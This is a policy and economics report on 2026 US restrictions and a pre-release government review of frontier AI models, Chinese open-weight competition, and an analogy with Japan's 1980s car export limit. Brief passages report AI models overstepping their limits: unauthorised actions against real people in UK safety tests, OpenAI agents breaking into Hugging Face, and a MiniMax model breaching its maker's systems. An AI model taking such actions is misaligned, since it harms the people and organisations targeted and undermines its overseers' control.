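Still, some customers took the shutdown as a reason to use more than one supplier. Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, told Hürriyet Daily News that large companies used to pick either Anthropic or OpenAI, but now nobody buys only one. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge expected companies and governments to consider Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and the better Chinese open-weight models. These are opinions, and the change Michels described had taken a year and a half.

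Two companies did switch some of their work to models built on Chinese ones in August. Thomson Reuters moved document-review tasks from Claude to its own model, which it built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The legal software company Harvey, which had relied on American models, built a new one on the Chinese model Kimi K3. Thomson Reuters cited cost and the performance of a specialised model, and neither company's switch seems to have had much to do with the June orders.

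The restrictions may have a more lasting effect on governments' plans for home-grown models, though these also began earlier. South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models. After the order to Anthropic, the founder of Upstage, a Korean AI company, called AI a "strategic national asset" and said the country should become as self-reliant as possible. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, which would have replaced one American supplier with another that the US government was about to restrict. National models could take years to build, so they would win any customers from American labs long after the restrictions.

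### Kimi K3 and the quality gap

GLM-5.2 was about as good as American models that customers could still buy, so it could replace little of what the government had withheld. David Sacks, the White House adviser, described it as just below Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic never stopped selling. On some coding tests, it beat GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model on general sale at the time.

Kimi K3 was a more serious substitute. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released it in mid-July as an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that it outperformed Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis and trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It ranked above those two for front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The limit on GPT-5.6 had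 ended about a week before Kimi K3's release. If both restrictions had still been in force, Kimi K3 would have given the public part of what the two labs were withholding.

The gap between Chinese and American models has changed a lot since then, and estimates depend on the test. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October. Scores listed on OpenRouter in September put Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

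By December the Chinese labs had fallen well behind. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that on 8 December no Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis's top ten. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been only 4 points. Some of the increase is because Artificial Analysis had changed its test to give more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks for AI agents. But Huxiu also reports that the best American score rose by 7 points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by 1.

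Some Chinese models have also lost their price advantage. In the same tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57.

For a restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks, the gap in hacking ability matters more than the overall score. Before the restrictions, CAISI, the US government's testing body, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind leading American models across several fields. CAISI's later estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability is less certain because it used a single set of 41 tasks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British government testers had put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

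In September the gap looked even shorter. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee reported that an American lab had found Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

### Washington's plans for Chinese models

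A ban on Chinese models would stop American businesses from turning to them when the government restricts American labs. After Kimi K3 came out, the Trump administration considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists limits on government purchasing, security warnings and the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. The Entity List alone would probably do little, since Z.ai was already on it and developers using OpenRouter still took up its GLM-5.2 model within days.

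*Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 startups opposed a ban in letters to Trump and other officials. Signatories included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of American startups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, and asked for targeted safeguards instead.

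The startups had an interest in cheap models, but their point about Anthropic and OpenAI matters for joint withholding. A ban on Chinese models would protect the restricted labs from competition in their largest market, so they would lose less by withholding and might even come to like the arrangement. The ban would do less for security, because attackers abroad could still download the models.

It would also be hard to enforce at home. The House report points out that a company can download a model, adapt it and rename it, which makes its origin difficult to trace. The committees' recommendations include building an American alternative and keeping better track of which models companies run.

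The administration had not banned Chinese models by late November. It had also not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List for distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). In November officials were considering a milder measure, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It would require companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen, to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI.

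The government has been more willing to restrict what Chinese labs can buy. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop them from using advanced American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule could slow the development of their next models, but it cannot affect the ones they have already published.

### Beijing's limits on its own labs

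The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials spent about a month discussing possible limits on overseas access to both closed and open models with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others. The talks overlapped with the American restrictions. The officials wanted to keep advanced technology in China and worried that Washington would use Mythos against Chinese interests.

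The rules that followed were much weaker. On 16 October, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and required companies to register before exporting them. Technology that is already public, such as open-sourced technology, is exempt. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that the draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases and lets foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration by 22 October. In August, Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) argued that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control, and the draft doesn't settle this.

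Some Chinese labs have started to restrict their own releases. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), MiniMax removed certain capabilities from the public version of M4 and planned to offer them only to approved Chinese research institutions. In MiniMax's own tests, the model had broken cryptographic schemes with no known public attacks and found ways into the company's own systems. DeepSeek has set stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. This account comes from the Global Times, a state newspaper with an obvious interest in making Chinese labs look responsible. But a lab that competes on openness puts itself at a disadvantage when it removes a dangerous capability before publishing a model.

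If more Chinese labs withheld models, an American restriction would last longer, even without an agreement between the two countries. Each government would be limiting its own labs because it feared hackers or wanted to keep its technology to itself. Any capable lab that kept publishing everything could still undermine the restriction.

### How much the restrictions leaked

The case for serious leakage rests more on what customers learned than on June's traffic. Cline and Kilo Code, two popular coding tools, added GLM-5.2 on the day it came out, so their users could choose it without changing tools. A developer who has set up a second supplier can switch much faster in the next shutdown. A few users could also matter far more than their share of traffic suggests. The House report says that someone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing, and that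 an attacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn used a tool running on a DeepSeek model.

There is much better evidence that the restrictions that actually happened had a small and temporary effect. Chinese labs' share of OpenRouter traffic barely changed, American businesses kept signing up with Anthropic, and Fable 5 was a small part of what they bought. The best Chinese models of December are further behind than those of July were.

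That would probably not have held for a six-month restriction. Kimi K3 would have competed with the withheld models from the second month, and by September anyone could download a model with roughly the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. The House committees believe Chinese labs owe much of their progress to copying American models, so longer withholding might have slowed Z.ai. But Z.ai matched Mythos Preview at building exploits within about five months, even though Anthropic never put that model on general sale.

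## The standing review of new models since July 2026

When GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July, the US government was no longer holding back either lab. But Trump had already told agencies to set up a review of new frontier models, and by August the largest American labs had agreed to take part. OpenAI had expected something like this. It called its June preview a short-term step towards "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026).

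### The order of 2 June

The review comes from an executive order that Trump signed ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

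- ask whether a model it is developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, not from its public release, as press reports often suggest. It doesn't limit how long the model can then stay with those partners. If GPT-5.6 had gone through a full 30-day review before its 13-day preview, the public would have waited 43 days.

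The window is short, probably because Trump worried about slowing the industry down. He called off a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier draft, and PBS quotes him as saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Nothing in the order lets officials block a release, and under one clause the section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. The June export controls contradict the spirit of that clause, and the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls them a "stark contradiction" of it. But the clause limits only what that section authorises, and Lutnick relied on a separate export-control law. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

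### Who chooses the early users

The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It did not give the clearinghouse authority over who may use a model. But in July, CNBC reported that the clearinghouse, known as Gold Eagle, would decide which organisations got early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, Anthropic had kept its own list of partners for Mythos, called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak.

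Accounts of CNBC's report differ on whether government approval was already required. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, wrote that both lists now needed it, while Quartz (2026) described approval as a power that Gold Eagle would have. The White House replied that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

The two sides may have been talking about different things, since a lab could be free to stay out of the process and still need approval for its partners once it joined. The order says that labs and the government "collaborate" on choosing partners, but not who decides if they disagree. In June the government decided, and sent Anthropic a list of the organisations that could regain access to Mythos 5.

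### The August framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and briefed companies on it the next day. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the companies at the briefing, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. The AI Now Institute also lists Microsoft as a participant.

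No lab seems to have refused in public. Meta's agreement is the most notable, because in June Meta was the last major US developer outside the government's testing scheme. Three days after Trump signed the order, OpenAI had promised to let federal agencies assess its models, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order*. xAI signed a testing agreement in May, but it is on neither list of participants.

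The labs had reasons to join besides fear of another export order. The law firm Steptoe noted that voluntary review comes with incentives. But fear of harsher government action was probably one of the reasons even before June. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that labs saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps".

The White House chose not to publish the framework and still had not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Its known contents come from leaks. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it defined neither term clearly. Officials from several agencies review the models, and they want versions that are as close to launch as possible.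 *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models are exempt.

The government also now publishes less about its tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order.

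That makes foreign testers more important as a source of public information. In July the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it published the result. In September there was a request for US agencies to test new models before the British institute does. They could then raise a problem with a lab before anyone outside the American process knew about it. The institute has continued testing regardless, and on 1 December it published results for two newer OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

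### How long each model waited

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the only model a lab is known to have put through the review. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and that it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI then planned to ask government agencies to evaluate the model before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

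OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, giving it first to members of the Daybreak programme and promising it to paying subscribers "in the coming days" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model. He said the process was voluntary, but "we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)).

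If the review began after the announcement of 7 August, it took at most 27 days, and it may not have delayed the launch. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI attributes a delay of several weeks to its own safety rules, which require stronger safeguards for a model at the critical level. OpenAI did not announce that the safeguards were good enough until two days before the launch, so its work on them probably determined the launch date.

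| Model | Release | Known delay | Who caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Several weeks | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never | Planned for October, then shelved | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | None reported | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | None reported | – |

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by its own decision, and nothing suggests that the government asked it to. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported the decision on 29 September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

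These two decisions fit poorly with the simple game, in which a lab wants to release once its rival has. OpenAI held Astra back even though Anthropic's Fable 5 was on sale throughout August. OpenAI may have feared another security failure more than lost customers, because its agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In February, by contrast, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause training of models it could not control, partly because it thought the world might be less safe if one developer stopped and others didn't.

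Neither lab seems to have said whether the government reviewed Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, or for how long. Any reviews could have been quick and uneventful, or the labs may have agreed not to discuss them, since the order allows nondisclosure terms.

### Whether a lab could skip the review

The review has no statute behind it, so the government's main threat is another export order. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access when it lifted the controls on Fable 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes Anthropic as the government's public example of what it can do.

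How well this threat works depends on how much time the review costs. If a lab that skips it risks a 19-day shutdown like Anthropic's, the same comparison as for OpenAI's June preview gives these thresholds:

| Days the review adds before launch | Chance of a shutdown needed to deter skipping |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 19 | 100% |
| 30 | Not possible |

A weak threat is enough to make a lab comply with a review that overlaps with its own safety work, as Astra's seems to have done. A full 30-day review of a finished model would lose a lab more sales than the June shutdown did, so labs would comply only if they feared something worse. The government asks for models that are nearly ready to launch, which reduces the overlap and makes the arrangement harder to sustain.

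A limit on internal use would raise the cost further. According to Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan reads this as a limit on the lab's own staff, though it could apply only to the government's copy. Suppose Nolan is right and a day of internal use is worth a quarter of a day's sales. A review that delays launch by 10 days and keeps staff off the model for 30 would then cost the equivalent of 17.5 days of sales, and the chance of a shutdown would have to be 92 percent. OpenAI already limits internal use for its own reasons. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use.

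Officials can also penalize a lab without a statute by slowing its later reviews, because each lab submits another model within months. An extra ten days on each of a lab's next three reviews would delay it by 30 days in total. But this works only on a lab that keeps submitting models. If a lab stopped, the government would have to fall back on an export order, and no court has decided whether it can lawfully use one this way.

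The legal doubt probably helps the labs little, because even if they won in court as quickly as Anthropic won its first victory against the Pentagon, they would already have lost about a month of sales. So the threat is credible for short reviews. As far as anyone outside the process knows, it has not yet been needed for a long one.

### What the labs can see of each other's reviews

If every lab waited 30 days for every model, none would lose much ground to the others, because each new model and the rival model that replaced it would both arrive a month late. The labs would lose ground mainly to suppliers outside the review. In the earlier example, the outsider's model improves by 2 points a month, so a 30-day wait lets it get 2 points closer.

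Unequal treatment is more of a problem. If officials held one lab's model for 30 days and its rival's for five, the rival would gain 25 days on the market. Neither lab could easily find out, because review start dates, unlike launch dates, are not public. A lab also can't see what its rival promised in order to get through review.

A lab may not know whether a rival took part in the review. Suppose that labs submit 90 of every 100 covered models and publicly mention the review for half of those. Then 45 reviewed models go unmentioned, as do the ten that skipped the review. If a rival launches a model without any mention of a review, the chance that it skipped the review is therefore 10/55, or 18 percent. That is too low to justify retaliation, so other labs could miss an occasional defection. The government would notice, because it knows which models it has received.

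At the August meetings, each lab learned that its main rivals had accepted the same terms, which is knowledge the labs lacked in June. This brings the arrangement closer to a hub with a rim. There is still no sign that any lab made its agreement conditional on the others'. If the government stopped asking for models, it is hard to see why the labs would keep submitting them.

### Whether the review favours large labs

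Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A large lab that has read the rules can plan its launch around them, while a smaller lab with a closed model near the frontier has to guess whether they apply to it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) confirms that uninvited companies did not learn what was in the rules. Some smaller developers also worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models.

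But the review delays only the strongest closed models, which the large labs make. A company catching up with an open-weight model doesn't have to wait. For now, the delay probably hurts large labs more than a government seal helps them, since there is little sign that customers choose models based on official review. The review would favor large labs more if the threshold stayed fixed while models improved, because more small developers would then cross it without knowing the rules.

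The exemption for open models is a bigger weakness than any favour to incumbents. It leaves out the Chinese models that could replace what American labs withhold, although a voluntary American review could hardly have reached those anyway. Among American releases, the review oddly covers closed models, which a lab can switch off, but not open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Few labs would give up sales to avoid a month's delay, but a lab that was undecided about publishing its weights would have one more reason to do so.

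### Bills in Congress

Critics on both left and right have called the arrangement licensing under another name. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that it looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. The Center for American Progress worries more that a president could show favouritism by secretly holding back one company's model and clearing a competitor's.

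Members of Congress have introduced at least two bills on the subject, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would move oversight of frontier models to a civilian-led federal framework. The Center for American Progress describes both bills as early attempts to deal with these problems. The Center wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

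Such a law would establish that the government can stop a release, so labs could no longer hope that a court would rule otherwise. It could also reassure labs that complying would protect them from penalties, which the Pentagon dispute had given them reason to doubt.

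## Japan's limit on car exports to the United States, 1981–1994

Japan's limit on car exports began much as OpenAI's June preview did, with a request from the US government and the prospect of harsher measures if it was refused. The limit lasted 13 years, although the US government stopped asking for it after four. Economists still disagree about whether the restricted carmakers made money from the limit. If they did, it was more like a cartel than a penalty.

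### How American pressure produced the limit

The idea of a voluntary limit came from a trade union, the United Auto Workers, which sent an official to Japan in March 1974 to ask for one (Atsumi, 2017, *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles*). High petrol prices had shifted demand to small cars, and American carmakers had laid off more than 200,000 workers. The Japanese side refused, and Japan's car exports to the United States rose from 684,000 in 1974 to 1.82 million in 1980.

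By then imports had 26 percent of the American market, and the three big American carmakers lost more than $4 billion that year. The union and Ford asked the US International Trade Commission to restrict imports. They failed, but the Reagan administration took office in January 1981 and pressed Japan to limit its car exports. In April the US trade representative, William Brock, reached a deal with the head of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI).

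MITI set a ceiling of 1.68 million cars for the year to March 1982 and promised to end the limit by March 1984 whatever happened. Pressure from Congress made that promise hard to keep. In December 1982 the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring cars to have a minimum level of local content. The Senate shelved it, but its supporters reintroduced it two months later. MITI extended the limit even though American carmakers earned $6.3 billion in 1983. The ceiling stayed at 1.68 million for the first three years, rose to 1.85 million in the fourth and 2.3 million from 1985, and was 1.65 million in the last two years.

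### A quota for each carmaker

MITI divided the ceiling among the carmakers. Its allocations loosely followed their existing market shares, according to the most detailed study of the limit's effects, *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* (1999) by Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes. Rysman (2009) reproduces the study's main results in *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization*.

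Individual quotas removed the usual reason to cheat, which is to take customers from the other firms. A carmaker that had used its quota could not ship more cars, so a price cut would only have reduced its earnings on cars it was going to sell anyway. In the withholding game, this is like lowering D, the profit from defecting alone, to C or less, as a large enough penalty would. If MITI had set only a national total, each carmaker would have had a reason to ship as many cars as possible before the others used up the limit.

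A carmaker could still have exceeded its quota, but this would have been difficult to hide because carmakers had to report their exports to MITI every month and the US International Trade Commission published its own import figures. In each of the first four years, imports were within about 1 percent of the ceiling.

*What Do Voluntary Export Restraints Do?* (Krishna, 1988) describes an arrangement like this as a legal cartel organised by the agency that runs it. Legality mattered to the carmakers, and in 1981 the US Attorney General reassured them that obeying their government should not break American antitrust law.

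### Why an exporter might welcome a limit

The simplest reason is that, under a voluntary limit, the Japanese carmakers kept the extra money from higher prices. If the United States had used a tariff to make their cars scarcer, the US government would have collected that money.

Harris (1984), in *Why Voluntary Export Restraints are 'Voluntary'*, gave a second reason, which applies even if the limit is no lower than current sales. Suppose a home firm and a foreign firm sell similar cars and compete on price. Normally, if the home firm raises its price, many of its customers switch to the foreign firm. Once the foreign firm is at its limit, it can't serve them, so it raises its own price instead. The home firm expects this, so it charges more. Both firms end up with higher prices and profits without any agreement between them.

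Krishna (1985), in *Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices*, an early version of an article published in 1989, has an example that shows how this works. Each firm has no costs and sells

10 − 1.5 × its own price + its rival's price.

Without a limit, each firm charges 5, sells 7.5 cars and earns 37.5. If the home firm alone raised its price to 7, it would sell 4.5 cars and earn 31.5.

Now suppose the foreign firm may sell no more than the 7.5 cars it already sells. If the home firm charges 7, customers want 9.5 foreign cars at the old price of 5, so the foreign firm can raise its price to 6.33, at which customers want 7.5. At these prices, the home firm sells 5.83 cars and earns 40.8, and the foreign firm earns 47.5.

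This is the outcome if the home firm sets its price first and the foreign firm follows, as Harris assumed. Krishna asked what happens if both firms set their prices at the same time. A foreign price of 6.33 is then too high to last, because the home firm would earn more, 44.5, by undercutting it at 5.44. At a foreign price of 5.65, the home firm earns the same whether it charges 7 and relies on the limit or charges 5.22 and competes normally. In equilibrium it picks between these two prices at random, charging 7 about 19 percent of the time. When it charges 7, more people want foreign cars than the limit allows, and Krishna assumes that those who get one can resell it at the higher market price.

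| | No limit | Home firm sets its price first | Both set prices at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home price | 5 | 7 | 7 or 5.22 |
| Foreign price | 5 | 6.33 | 5.65 |
| Home profit | 37.5 | 40.8 | 40.8 on average |
| Foreign profit | 37.5 | 47.5 | 38.9 on average |

If the two firms colluded fully, they would charge 10 for each car and earn 50 each, so the limit gives them only part of what they could get by colluding. In the last column, the foreign firm sells 6.9 cars on average, below its limit of 7.5. A limit can therefore raise prices even in a year when exports fall short of it.

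The exporter gains only if the limit isn't too strict. When the home firm sets its price first, the exporter earns more with a limit than without one as long as the limit stays above about 3.9 cars, roughly half its original sales. Below that, the higher price no longer makes up for the lost sales.

The result also depends on how the firms compete. Krishna notes that a limit at current sales has no effect if the firms choose quantities instead of prices, or if their products are complements instead of substitutes. Mai and Hwang (1988) showed in *Why Voluntary Export Restraints Are Voluntary* that the exporter can lose if the two firms were already holding back output to keep prices up, because the limit stops the exporter from raising its own output when the home firm expands. Karikari (1991) replied in *On Why Voluntary Export Restraints Are Voluntary* that the exporter gains if demand is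 linear and costs are constant.

Krishna points out that in repeated games, a limit reduces what a firm can gain by breaking a collusive arrangement but also makes it harder to punish others for doing so. A limit could therefore make collusion easier or harder to sustain. In the car industry, though, the quotas left the Japanese firms so little room to cheat on each other that punishment was hardly needed.

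### Costlier cars, American factories and quota shares

The limit applied to the number of cars, not their value, so carmakers had a reason to ship more expensive ones. If scarcity adds $1,000 to the price of every imported car, a $5,000 car costs 20 percent more but a $10,000 car costs only 10 percent more, which makes the more expensive car a relatively better buy. A 25 percent tariff would raise both prices by the same percentage.

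Feenstra (1988), in *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, compared Japanese cars with Japanese compact trucks between 1979 and 1985. The cars came under the quota in April 1981, while the trucks had faced a 25 percent tariff since August 1980. The cars became substantially better equipped, but the trucks showed no clear change. This is good evidence that the quota caused the upgrading, because a general improvement in Japanese vehicles should have shown up in the trucks too.

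Buyers got some value for the extra money, but less than they paid. In later work, Feenstra argued that buyers valued the added features at less than those features had previously cost, and he estimated the waste at between a quarter and a third of the value of the upgrading. American carmakers may also have disliked the change, since Japanese firms moved into the larger cars that Detroit relied on. Acura, Lexus and Infiniti all started while the limit was in force, according to Cato Institute commentary.

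The carmakers also built factories in the United States, and MITI's limit did not cover the cars made there. Honda started production in 1982, and Nissan, Toyota, Mazda, Mitsubishi, Subaru and Isuzu had followed by the end of 1989. Honda had set up its American manufacturing subsidiary in 1978, so the limit probably sped up a move that at least some firms were already planning.

| Year | Exports from Japan | Made in the US by Japanese firms | Total |
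|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.82m | 0 | 1.82m |
| 1985 | 2.22m | 0.25m | 2.47m |
| 1990 | 1.88m | 1.32m | 3.20m |
| 1993 | 1.45m | 1.54m | 2.99m |

Leakage usually comes from outside suppliers, but here the restricted firms caused much of it themselves. By 1990 they supplied about three quarters more cars than in 1980, although their exports had hardly changed. American workers built the additional cars, so the union got much of what it wanted.

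A third way for the carmakers to adapt was to export some cars at a loss to protect their future quotas, which could have lowered prices. If MITI based future quotas on market share, a firm that left part of its quota unused risked getting a smaller one later. Suppose a carmaker loses $200 on a car this year but keeps the right to export one next year at an extra profit of $300. At a discount factor of 0.9, that right is worth $270 today, more than the $200 loss. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes suggest that some firms did this during the recession of the early 1980s, when they might otherwise have exported less. A quota can therefore replace one kind of competition with another if firms have to compete for their shares of it.

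### When the limit raised prices

Krishna reports that the limit was about 5 percent below existing imports and that the price of imported Japanese cars rose by almost 20 percent in the first year. An estimate by Levinsohn implies that each 1 percent rise in price cut demand for Japanese cars by about 1.6 percent, so a 5 percent cut in supply should have raised prices by only about 3 percent. Krishna suggests that the limit also made firms compete less, as the theory predicts.

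But the cars were also getting better, and a simple comparison of average prices can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of the limit. Kim (1996), in *U.S. Strategic Trade Policy and Japanese Automobiles*, attributed most of the rise in Japanese prices to quality. A thesis, *The cost of the voluntary export restraint of Japanese automobile exports*, estimated that the limit added only $95 to the price of a car in 1981 and $241 in 1984.

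Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes tried to solve this problem with a model of the whole American car market from 1971 to 1990. They used 2,217 observations of car models' prices, sales and features to estimate what buyers wanted and what each car cost to make. They then calculated the tax on each Japanese car that would have led to the same prices as the limit did. A tax of zero would mean the limit had no effect on prices. The table shows their estimates beside the import figures, which cover years beginning in April. An estimate is statistically reliable if it is at least about twice its standard error.

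| Year | Imports compared with the limit | Equivalent tax per car | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 0.0% | −$85 | $187 |
| 1982 | −0.1% | −$22 | $228 |
| 1983 | +1.0% | $1 | $248 |
| 1984 | +0.8% | $403 | $245 |
| 1985 | +4.0% | $361 | $303 |
| 1986 | +0.5% | $675 | $307 |
| 1987 | −5.1% | $1,558 | $353 |
| 1988 | −15.6% | $1,490 | $379 |
| 1989 | −19.6% | $1,277 | $458 |
| 1990 | −23.7% | $1,063 | $469 |

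The import figures conflict with the model's price estimates. Imports were at the ceiling in the early years, when the model shows no effect on prices, and well below it in the later years, when the model shows a large effect.

The early years are easier to explain because demand was weak. The main US bank lending rate was close to 19 percent in 1981, and carmakers may have filled their quotas only to keep their allocations or build up stocks. The president of the United Auto Workers complained at the time that the ceiling was too high to make much difference.

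The later estimates are more doubtful. Aizcorbe (2007) used exchange rates to test whether the limit was binding. When a quota is binding, scarcity sets the price of an imported car, so a stronger yen mainly reduces the carmaker's margin. When it isn't, a stronger yen raises the price of Japanese cars, and then the price of competing American ones. Aizcorbe concluded that the limit was not binding after 1986 but may have been binding before then, which is roughly the reverse of the other study's result.

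The import figures make Aizcorbe's conclusion more plausible for the late 1980s. The yen rose sharply after 1985, yet Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes found that exchange rates had almost no effect on costs in their model, a result they called surprising. Some of the effect they attributed to the limit may have come from the stronger yen. But the limit might still have raised some prices if one carmaker used up its quota while others had room to spare.

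### Who gained

The limit probably raised American carmakers' profits. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes estimated the total increase at about $10 billion, with a standard error of about $7 billion. They put the net loss to the United States at close to $3 billion, with a standard error of $7.5 billion, so the country as a whole might have gained. The two estimates imply that American buyers lost about $13 billion. A tariff would have been about $8.3 billion better for the United States, though that figure is just as uncertain.

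American carmakers' profits rose, but they did not sell many more cars. A study by Pinelopi Goldberg, which Atsumi summarises, found that the limit raised their sales in 1983, 1984 and 1987, but by less than it reduced Japanese sales. Some buyers chose German cars, and some poorer households gave up on buying a new car.

The limit did not apply to European carmakers, so they could raise their prices without a quota capping their sales. In *Effects of the U.S.-Japan Auto VER on European Prices*, Dinopoulos and Kreinin (1988) studied these prices using supply functions, less formal evidence and a hedonic regression, which estimates how much of a car's price its features explain. They concluded that European producers raised their prices by nearly a third. They estimated that the United States lost $3.4 billion to European producers and $2.4 billion to Japanese ones in 1984. They put the total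 cost for 1982 at just over $4 billion, or about $180,000 for each of the 22,358 American jobs saved.

The rise of almost a third in European car prices seems too large for the limit alone to explain. If scarcity barely raised the price of Japanese cars, it is unlikely to have raised European prices so much. But one would expect some increase in the prices of suppliers outside a restriction.

The gain to Japanese carmakers is the most disputed figure. For 1984, the equivalent tax of $403 on about two million imported cars comes to $0.8 billion, a third of Dinopoulos and Kreinin's estimate for the same year. In another estimate by Feenstra, which Atsumi cites, American buyers transferred between $2.2 billion and $7.9 billion abroad in the mid-1980s. Rysman summarises the 1999 study as showing that Japanese profits rose. In most of these studies the restricted firms gained something, but the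 amount depends on how much of the price rise came from better cars and how well the industry's cars would have sold without a limit.

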